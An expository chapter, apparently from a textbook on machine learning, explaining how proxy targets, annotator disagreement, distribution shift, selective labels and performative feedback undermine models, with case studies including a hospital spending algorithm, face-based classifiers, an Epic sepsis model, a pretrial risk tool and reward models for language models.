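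E(Y | X = x) = E(T | X = x) + E(U | X = x)

so a model that fits its labels perfectly has learned the construct plus the average labelling error at each x. If clerks make random typing errors in hospital bills, the last term is zero. The modeller needs more cases but arrives at the same function. If the error depends on the features, the model learns it as it would any other pattern.

Jacobs and Wallach divide the checks on a measurement into reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct hasn't changed. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. It is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven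 aspects of it.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | By income, a chief executive ranks above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests leave out undetected crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, validated measures? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
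| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | A measure of status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that nobody used to build it? | Height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | People of lower status should have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | A worktop set by standing height is no use to a cook in a wheelchair |

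Predictive validity is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-back cases. A model of arrests is accurate if it predicts further arrests, but to have predictive validity as a measure of crime, it would have to predict some other outcome associated with crime. Convergent validity can also mislead. Two risk scores trained on arrests will probably agree with each other, but their agreement doesn't confirm that either one measures crime.

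### Spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find candidates. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, target and scores of one widely used algorithm. Its features came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. Its target was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

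The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 per cent of scores, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than White patients with the same score.

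The same scores showed little racial bias as predictions of spending. In the top 5 per cent of scores, later care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The explanation is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist appointments, though more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other possible causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

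To estimate how the scores affected access to the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. No real algorithm could achieve that, because the simulation compared patients by their actual health in the year being predicted, which is unknown when the prediction is made.

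Obermeyer and colleagues got a more realistic figure by training three models on the same features, each with a different target. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores from each model.

| Target | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
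| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' judgement made far less difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it, so the count probably still understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. The programmes exist to help people, so the construct that matters most is the benefit from extra care. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most.

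### Why a better fit does not help

Greater accuracy would not have fixed this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, with 100 patients in each group at every level of need from 1 to 10. Spending is $1,000 per unit of need in the first group and $700 in the second. The programme has 500 places and gives them to the patients with the highest predicted spending.

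A crude model given only need predicts the average of the two groups, $850 per unit. A better model can also tell the groups apart, even without a column for group, because dividing last year's bills by last year's need reveals the group.

| | Crude model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted spending | $825 | $0 |
| Places for the first group | 250 | 400 |
| Places for the second group | 250 | 100 |
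| Average need of patients selected | 9.2 | 8.8 |

The better model predicts spending perfectly, so it also reproduces the gap in spending between the two groups. It admits patients from the first group with a need of 7 and turns away patients from the second with a need of 9. It would still score much better than the other model on held-back cases, because their targets are also spending.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that, after accounting for the other features, a feature is positively related to the proxy but negatively related or unrelated to the construct. Leaving it out of a model that is linear in that feature then gives a smaller average squared error on the construct. If two people have the same number of past arrests but only one lives in a heavily policed area, that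 person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses the area will predict new arrests better, but may predict new offences worse.

They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Both of their models predicted spending, one from 150 features and the other from 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, whatever the size of the programme, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The usual advice to give a model every available feature still holds when the label differs from the construct only by random noise, but a modeller needs to know something about how the labels were produced to tell whether that is the case.

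### What followed

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, the company then kept the features and the training method but changed the target to an index combining health and spending. The difference fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

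The company, Optum, publicly thanked the researchers for their "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost", Healthcare Finance News reported. The model did predict cost well, but the study's point was that predicting cost well isn't enough.

Later researchers have looked for ways to spot a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) presents a method that needed only 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data, to pick the least biased of three targets: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. Such a method can only compare targets that a hospital has already recorded.

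A 2024 US federal rule forbids health providers to discriminate through "patient care decision support tools". According to CustomsMobile's copy of *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, providers must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, sex, age and similar characteristics. A court struck down other parts of the rule, on gender identity, in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force. The duty to identify tools concerns features, however. The algorithm in the study would have qualified because it used age and sex, but someone checking its inputs for race would have found nothing wrong. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) urges health systems to audit tools before buying them and to demand transparency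 from vendors, partly because federal requirements are narrowing.

### Choosing a target that can be predicted

Spending was an attractive target because insurers already had it in their files. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report in *Measurement as Bricolage* that such choices are common. In late 2023 they interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about past projects and a hypothetical one. Textbooks on measurement tell researchers to define a construct, design a test for it and then collect data. The interviewees mostly had to start with data collected for another purpose. They tried a target, looked at the results and adjusted it. Guerdan and colleagues call this bricolage, the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with whatever is available.

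The interviewees wanted a target to satisfy five criteria:

- validity;
- predictability, meaning that a model can predict it well enough;
- simplicity, so that colleagues can understand and maintain the model;
- portability to other schools or hospitals;
- modest demands on money, time and data.

The interviewees compromised on validity more readily than on predictability. One would not go ahead with a project if the model's AUC was below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Validity is easier to compromise on because it has no comparable number.

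Some interviewees replaced a target that their models could not predict, a practice that Guerdan and colleagues call swapping. One wanted to predict "health complications" in people with diabetes and began with heart disease, but switched to kidney function when heart disease proved hard to predict. The blood measurements available as features were so closely related to kidney function that they overlapped with the definition of the target, so good performance may have meant little. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, and would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

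Swapping one target for another is reasonable if the name changes too. A model that predicts kidney trouble is more useful than one that fails to predict heart disease. But if people still call the kidney model's output a risk of "health complications", a patient at high risk of a heart attack may look safe.

Another interviewee wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students. The team predicted students' school grades from their standardised test scores and took the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. In the notation of Y = f(X) + ε, they treated ε as work ethic, but ε also includes the effects of illness, jobs after school and generous marking. The interviewee had some evidence for the measure, since students with poor work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched later records of who stayed and graduated. But a student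 might also copy homework and drop out because of night shifts rather than a poor work ethic.

Other data scientists were more careful. One who worked on animal diseases revised the target definition with vets 20 to 30 times, checking clinical notes for animals that the current version misclassified. Another abandoned a model for coeliac disease because only patients who already looked ill had test results. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that data scientists do think about validity, though usually without using the technical terms for it. They recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the study shows that these practices exist but not how common they are.

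### How people make ground truth

If no existing record will do, a team has to create labels. In *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), the sociologist Florian Jaton describes a group of computer scientists he followed as they did this. They wanted an algorithm to mark the parts of a picture that catch the eye. Existing databases mostly contained pictures with one obvious object, which the group thought too simple, so they collected more complicated pictures and paid online workers to mark what stood out. Then they designed an algorithm to reproduce the marks and used the marks to score it.

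Jaton argues that the group had no definite problem to solve until they had chosen the pictures and decided what to ask the workers. These choices determined what the function would be, whereas textbooks present training data as a sample from a function that already exists. The result need not be arbitrary, because what catches people's eyes is a fact about people, and asking enough of them is a sensible way to find out.

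For *Ground truth tracings* (2023), Edward Kang talked to people at companies that build voice-analysis systems and found that whether a task counted as learnable depended on how practitioners set up the ground truth. Suppose a company wants to detect whether job applicants are confident. It can't observe confidence, but it can pay people to rate recordings for it. If the ratings vary consistently with the sound of the voice, a network can learn to predict them, even if all the raters share a mistaken belief that confident people speak in low voices. Kang therefore recommends tracing each step by which a team turned the original question into a label.

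Teams usually collect several ratings for each case and combine them by majority vote or averaging. This works well if there is one right answer and the annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time.

Combining annotators' judgements into one label works badly when people disagree for a reason. Suppose ten annotators judge whether two online comments are offensive. The first is a borderline insult, and four of the ten happen to call it offensive. The second contains a slur that only members of one minority recognise, and the four annotators who belong to that minority all call it offensive. A majority vote labels both comments "not offensive", and averaging gives both 0.4, so neither method gives a model any information about the difference. Adding annotators in the same proportions would not help.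 If seven of the ten had belonged to the minority, however, the majority vote would have labelled the second comment offensive, so the label depends on who was hired to annotate.

Modellers can keep the disagreement between annotators. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a network to predict each annotator's answer separately. On seven tasks it did as well as or better than a network trained on combined labels, and the spread of its predictions helped to show where people would disagree. Gordon and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022) lets practitioners choose the make-up of a simulated jury of annotators. In a trial, their choices changed 14 per cent of the decisions. Somebody still has to choose the jury, but others can see and dispute the choice. Yang proposed giving each case several "inaccurate true targets" for a similar reason. These methods need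 more data than a majority vote, since a model needs enough answers from each annotator, or from people like them, to learn how they judge.

### Criminality and sexual orientation from faces

In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a neural network could tell criminals from non-criminals with almost 90 per cent accuracy. They used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 of whom the police had identified as criminals or wanted suspects. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published a study of photographs from an American dating site, in which they labelled people as gay or heterosexual by the sex of the partners they said they were looking for. Given one photograph each of a gay and a heterosexual man, their model picked out the gay man 81 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for human judges. For women the figures were 71 and 54 per cent.

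Neither result can establish what the label measures, because a test on held-back cases estimates the expected loss, E[L(Y, g(X))], which does not include the construct T. Two worlds could have exactly the same photographs and labels, even if a criminal disposition shows in the face in only one of them. In the other, the two sets of photographs come from different sources and the men in one set smile more. The model would get the same score in both worlds, and Sosa and Betancourt's proof implies that more photographs from the same sources would not tell the worlds apart.

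The police had supplied or published Wu and Zhang's photographs of criminals, and a program had collected those of non-criminals from the web. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov argued in *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017) that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling faintly, and that the differences in mouth shape reported in the study were consistent with this.

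The label would still be flawed even if the photographs were perfectly matched. It records whether the police want someone or a court has convicted him, which depends on the law as well as on his conduct. In England, a man who had sex with another man at home was committing a crime in 1966 but generally not in 1968, because the law had changed. The same conduct could therefore be labeled differently without any difference in the man's face.

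There is much less reason to build the model if it is meant to predict only police records and not character, though that narrower aim is consistent. The police already know who has been convicted, and the people they might want to screen are those without a record.

Sexual orientation is a harder case for the critics, because people can report it themselves. The label still leaves out anyone who hides their orientation or doesn't fit the site's options, but it measures orientation much better than a conviction measures criminality. The dispute is mainly about what the model detected. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and heterosexual people differed on average in whether they wore glasses, make-up or beards. They also pointed to differences in the angle of people's self-portraits. In a 2019 replication, John Leuner found that a model could beat chance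 even on heavily blurred photographs.

Wang and Kosinski said they published the work as a warning, because a hostile government could use the same methods. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model relies on jaws or on glasses. This is a good defence of using the model to make predictions on that site. It doesn't support their further suggestion that the results fit a theory about prenatal hormones, which would require the model to have detected the shape of the face. It also doesn't show that the model would work on passport photographs, where everyone has to pose the same way.

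The quoted accuracy also comes from comparing pairs, and picking individuals out of a population is much harder. Suppose a model correctly classifies 80 per cent of gay men and 80 per cent of heterosexual men, and one man in twenty is gay. Of every 1,000 men, it would label 40 gay men and 190 heterosexual men as gay, so more than four in five of those labels would be wrong.

Defenders of such research can fairly say that nobody observes any construct directly, and that demanding proof would rule out most of psychology. Jacobs and Wallach would agree that validity comes in degrees. But evidence of validity has to come from something other than the model's test score. For sexual orientation, researchers could photograph volunteers under identical conditions and compare the predictions with what the volunteers say about themselves in confidence. For criminality, most of the data available for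 comparison would be more police records.

### The target in language models

Language models seem to avoid these problems because nobody labels the data in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The features are a stretch of text, and the target is the next word in the document (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word). The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

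If the aim is to predict text, the target and the construct are the same. Most users want something else, such as true answers or sound advice, and for those purposes the next word is a proxy, because it is whatever somebody wrote, including errors, jokes and sales talk. A model that fits the text better may also reproduce a popular misconception more faithfully, at least when the surrounding text suggests that the writer believed it.

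Developers therefore train models further on targets that come closer to what they want. In 2022 OpenAI described how about 40 contractors had ranked a model's answers to the same request. The company fitted a second network, the reward model, to these rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a contractor prefers answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that early neural networks used. The developers then adjusted the language model to produce answers with high scores.

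The target here is constructed from contractors' rankings, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. If 70 per cent of them prefer answer A, the fitted difference in scores is 0.85, whether everyone finds the answers nearly equal or 70 per cent mildly prefer A and the other 30 per cent find it insulting. The rankings are also a proxy for helpfulness. A contractor who can't check a medical claim may prefer the answer that sounds more certain.

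Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to this practice, treating random errors as problems of reliability and systematic errors as problems of validity. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same answers would be perfectly reliable but might still favour long answers. Developers can check its verdicts against human ratings, but if the raters also favour long answers, their agreement with the judge will seem to confirm that its verdicts are valid.

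Some targets need no judge of this kind. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof line by line, so the checker's acceptance is about as close to the construct as a label can get, though the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. Developers can run tests on software, but code that passes them all may still fail on a case they don't cover. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a reply to a grieving person was kind, so developers still depend on somebody's rating for such targets.

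## What is assumed about data, and what happens when predictions change outcomes

A hospital can choose sensible features, label every patient correctly and still get a model that fails next year, because next year's patients may be different. The standard assumption, that past and future cases are independent draws from one data-generating distribution, rules this out. Statisticians call such cases independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. "Independent" means that someone who knew this distribution would learn nothing about one case from seeing another. (Whether such a distribution exists for people is a separate dispute.)

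Beyond what the abbreviation covers, the records have to include outcomes for a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on, and the distribution has to stay the same once people act on the predictions.

### Linked cases

Modellers usually estimate the error on new cases by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit a model on nine and measure its error on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the errors. Malik argues that this average is too low if the cases are linked.

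Suppose a school predicts exam marks from a file of last year's pupils, who all sat the same paper. The difficulty of the paper raises or lowers every mark, and this shared effect has a variance of 50 from year to year. Differences between pupils add another 50. The school's model predicts the average mark in the file for everybody. With many pupils in the file, that average includes the effect of last year's paper. When the model is tested on pupils from the file who were left out of the fitting, its errors therefore come only from differences between pupils, and the average squared error is 50. Next year's pupils will sit a new paper. The model's errors for them will include the effect of the old paper, the effect of the new one and the differences between pupils, which add up to an average squared error of 150.

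In general, the expected squared error contains the term −2 × Cov(Y, Ŷ), where Ŷ is the prediction for the case. This covariance is zero for a case that has no link with the training data. For the held-back pupils it is 50, because the same paper affected both their marks and the average, so the two errors differ by 100. In Malik's simulation of a similar situation, a flexible curve fitted to 100 linked points had an average error of 0.61 on the test set and 1.61 on fresh data. Splitting the file differently would not help, because all its cases share the same link, so the school needs marks from other years.

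If only some cases are linked, a modeller can keep linked cases together in either the training or the test data. Malik cites research on wearable sensors that recognise what people are doing. Accuracy was over 95 per cent when researchers split the recordings at random, which put the same people in both sets, but about 78 per cent when they tested on people who were not in the training data. For data ordered in time, a simulation by Bergmeir and colleagues found that holding out the final stretch estimated the true error well, while random splits gave errors about half as large. Social networks are harder to split, because almost any split leaves friendships between people in the training data and people in the test data.

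The right split also depends on how the model will be used. If it will fill in missing days in a weather record, the days on either side will be available, so a random split is a fair test.

Test cases also stop being independent of a model if people keep using them to choose between models. The competition site Kaggle guards against this by ranking contestants on a public test set during a contest and on a private one at the end. Malik mentions a contestant who kept submitting new versions and rose in the public ranking while unknowingly falling in the private one.

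### Cases that differ

Even a correct split tests a model only on the variation in the data. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, was correctly tested on separate blocks of time but still failed in use. Malik explains that the model relied on features associated with winter, and that flu and winter always coincided in its data.

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on. Researchers classify shifts by what stays the same:

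- In covariate shift, the mix of features changes, but cases with the same features have the same outcomes as before. A hospital may start to receive older patients, for example.
- In label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with that outcome look the same as before. An epidemic may make an illness more common without changing its symptoms.
- In concept shift, cases with the same features have different outcomes. A new treatment may save patients who would previously have died.

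Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features are recorded. In the example of the two towns, low-income borrowers with the same history of missed payments defaulted at the same rate in both, so a lender that records this history sees only covariate shift. A lender that doesn't record it sees the default rate among apparently identical borrowers rise from 50 to 70 per cent, which is concept shift.

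### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, built a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic built it with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and measured an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

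Part of this drop comes from the choice of target rather than from distribution shift, because the two sides measured different things. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that, according to Singh, Epic took its labels from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the useful one.

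Studies that apply the same definition at different hospitals give better evidence of shift. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition at four health systems, where the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 across 922,754 cases, with differences between sites far too large to be due to chance.

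Epic has since stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version, as Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) note in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A second version, released in 2022, lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four hospital systems. All four had made the adjustment, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the new algorithm. The score that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases still differed widely, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Even at the right threshold, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

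Shift can also happen within one hospital in weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who triggered one each day rose from 9 to 21 per cent, and Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. A jump in alerts is a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the model has got worse. In this case, hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the study didn't measure accuracy.

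### The pretrial tool

A change in how common an outcome is can make a score misleading without affecting its AUC. Suppose a tool flags 80 per cent of defendants who would be rearrested and 10 per cent of those who wouldn't. If 10 defendants in 100 would be rearrested, 47 per cent of those flagged would be. If only 1 in 100 would be, that falls to 7 per cent. The AUC is the same in both cases, because it only compares the scores of people who are rearrested with the scores of people who aren't.

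American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help decide whom to release before trial. APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021), a summary by an organisation that helps courts use the tool, reports that the PSA's developers drew on about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again from nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and it flags people at higher risk of arrest for a violent crime.

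Wang and colleagues cite the PSA as an example of distribution shift, because violent reoffending in some places was less than a tenth as common as in the training data. The figure comes from The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* and covers only people with the violence flag. In the development data, 7 per cent of these people were arrested for a violent crime while on release. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, prosecutors charged fewer than 1 per cent of them with such a crime between October 2017 and December 2018.

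This comparison probably exaggerates the shift, because not every arrest leads to a charge and critics say the county undercounted new violent charges. But the rate for flagged people does vary by place. It was 3 per cent in Kentucky, below the development figure, and 14 per cent in New Jersey, twice that figure.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation behind the tool, replied that the PSA works consistently everywhere and that courts can allow for local conditions when deciding what each risk level should lead to. This is a reasonable defence if judges need only a ranking of defendants. But the tool ranks them only modestly well, with AUCs between 0.55 and 0.68 in local studies. In Cook County, more than half of "high risk" defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, so it mattered whether the flag meant a risk of 7 per cent or 1 per cent. APPR advises courts to test the tool locally and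 retest it every few years, but forbids them to change the factors, their points or the scaling. A county that finds the scores too high can therefore change only what it does with them.

Reforms can also make a tool out of date. Text-message reminders can reduce missed court dates by as much as 25 per cent, and a tool built on older data will then overstate the risk of a missed date. Logan Koepke, a policy analyst, calls the results "zombie predictions". In Lucas County, Ohio, the share of defendants who missed court fell from 30 to 24 per cent after a package of reforms that included the PSA.

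### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determines which cases have a label.

Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them, lends to the 100 who seem reliable and refuses the rest. Ten of the borrowers default. If the bank had also lent to the 100 it refused, 50 of those would have defaulted. The default rate for this kind of file is therefore 10 per cent in the bank's records, but it would be 30 per cent if every applicant received a loan. If the bank replaces the officer with a model trained on these records, the model will predict 10 per cent, the bank will lend to everybody with such a file, and 30 per cent will default. Cross-validation would not reveal the error, because the held-back cases are also people whom the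 officer approved.

The records would have been sound if the officer had relied only on the file. The default rate among borrowers with features x would then equal the rate among all applicants with features x, provided that the bank lent to some applicants with every combination of features. Without the assumption that the officer relied only on the file, the bank can only work out upper and lower limits for the default rate. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 refused applicants might have defaulted, so the rate for the whole group is between 5 and 55 per cent. To narrow the range, the bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

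Selective labels complicate both cases above. A court that releases nearly everyone also releases riskier people, so a larger share of those it releases are likely to be rearrested. New Jersey releases 96 per cent of defendants and Kentucky 69 per cent, which a New Jersey court official said partly explains their different rearrest rates. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics, so the labels missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated.

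### People who change because of a category

Predictions can also change outcomes. The philosopher Ian Hacking described a looping effect, in which classifying people changes them and so makes the classification out of date. For example, a school may label some pupils "at risk of dropping out". Teachers treat them differently, and the pupils hear about the label. Some lose heart, while others work harder to prove it wrong. After a few years, pupils with the label no longer resemble the ones the school based it on, and the school has to revise its description of at-risk pupils.

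Hacking called such categories interactive kinds, in contrast to indifferent kinds such as mass, which doesn't change when somebody weighs an object. Pardo-Guerra argues that this instability is part of what social categories are, so better data collection can't remove it. The argument is strongest for labels that people know and care about, because a score that nobody sees or acts on can't change anyone.

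Feedback doesn't have to involve people's ideas about themselves. If a bank charges borrowers who look risky a higher interest rate, some will default because of the higher payments. Applicants who know how a bank scores them may change whatever the score measures, such as their number of credit lines, without becoming any more likely to repay.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) modeled this kind of feedback mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Instead of assuming one fixed distribution, they let the distribution depend on the model. For a model with parameters θ, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on the model's predictions.

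A model θ* is stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that θ* itself produces:

θ* minimises E[ loss of θ ] over all θ, with cases drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model on the new data would return the same model.

Suppose a school gives pupils more tutoring the higher their predicted risk of dropping out, and all pupils in a certain group have the same features. Their dropout rate is

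0.6 − 0.5 × predicted risk

The school retrains its model every year on the latest results.

| Year | Predicted risk | Dropout rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no model yet) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.4125 |

The rates settle at 0.4, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The model is then accurate, because it predicts that 40 per cent will drop out and 40 per cent do. But this rate depends on the amount of tutoring pupils get when the prediction is 0.4. If a new head teacher mistook 0.4 for the pupils' risk without tutoring and cancelled the tutoring, 60 per cent would drop out.

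In this example, the model's accuracy is a poor measure of its benefit. The dropout rate was lowest in the second year, when the prediction was wrong by 0.3. Retraining corrected the prediction, which reduced the tutoring and raised the dropout rate to 0.45.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures the strength of the feedback, which is how far the distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. The loss function determines γ and β. A high γ means the loss curves steeply around its lowest point, which determines the best model more precisely, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. For the squared loss in the school example, γ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1. The feedback strength is 0.5, so the condition holds, and each round of retraining halves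 the distance to 0.4.

If the feedback were twice as strong, with a dropout rate of 0.6 minus the full predicted risk, retraining would never settle. The rate would alternate between 0.6 and 0 from year to year. Retraining can still converge when the condition is broken, but Perdomo and colleagues showed that it is no longer guaranteed to.

Feedback can also make predictions come true. Suppose a bank's default rate is 0.1 plus half the predicted risk, because the bank charges more when the prediction is higher. If the first prediction is 0, repeated retraining gives predictions of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175, which approach 0.2. At 0.2, the predicted default rate equals the actual rate, even though half of the defaults result from the bank's own prices.

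Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the distribution it produces. The bank's stable prediction of 0.2 has an expected squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0 reduces the error to 0.1, because cheaper loans lead to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes more predictable. Stable and optimal models are close when the feedback is weak and the loss curves steeply enough, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which a stable model is arbitrarily worse than the optimal one.

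However, an optimal model may not benefit anyone. If the default rate were 0.5 plus half the predicted risk, the optimal model would predict that every borrower will default. It would have no error, because every borrower would default if loans were priced on that prediction.

It is hard to tell how strong such feedback is in practice. Sepsis alerts may prompt clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a sepsis case, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues raised this possibility but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the hospitals switched to the new model. The hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so a comparison with no alerts might have given a different result.

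### What the remedies relax and what they keep

Each technical remedy replaces one part of the i.i.d. assumption with a weaker assumption.

| Remedy | What it relaxes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out whole people, sites or periods | Independence within known groups | New groups resemble the old ones |
| Adjusting the model at each site | One distribution for all sites | One distribution over time at each site |
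| Robust training | One exact distribution | The future lies within a range chosen beforehand |
| Monitoring and retraining | One distribution for all time | Outcomes arrive, for a fair sample, before conditions change again |
| Causal models | Nobody intervenes | The causal relationships are known and stay the same |
| Performative optimisation | Predictions leave outcomes alone | The same model always has the same effect |

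Robust training chooses the model with the lowest worst-case loss over a range of possible distributions. Suppose an illness affects 20 per cent of patients at one hospital and 60 per cent at another, and 90 per cent of the training data come from the first. If a model has to predict the same risk for every patient, ordinary training predicts 0.24, with an expected squared error of 0.16 at the first hospital and 0.37 at the second. Robust training predicts 0.5, which raises the error at the first hospital to 0.25 and lowers it at the second to 0.25. A prediction of 0.5 has the same expected squared error whatever the illness rate, but in general robust training guarantees nothing about distributions outside the chosen range.

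Monitoring results are hard to interpret when predictions change outcomes, because a successful intervention can look like a failing model. In the school's second year, monitoring would have shown that the predictions were far too high, but this was because the tutoring had worked. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) presents a method for detecting drift caused by a model's own predictions. A school that knew the cause could keep the tutoring instead of simply retraining the model.

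A causal model would give the school dropout rates with and without tutoring. To estimate them, the school has to withhold tutoring from some randomly chosen pupils or assume that pupils who received different amounts were otherwise alike. That assumption can fail even with plenty of data. Malik describes a study of a telephone campaign to encourage voting. Researchers matched people on age, sex, party and past voting in a sample of over a million. Their estimate of the campaign's effect was still wrong, because people who can be reached by phone differ from those who can't.

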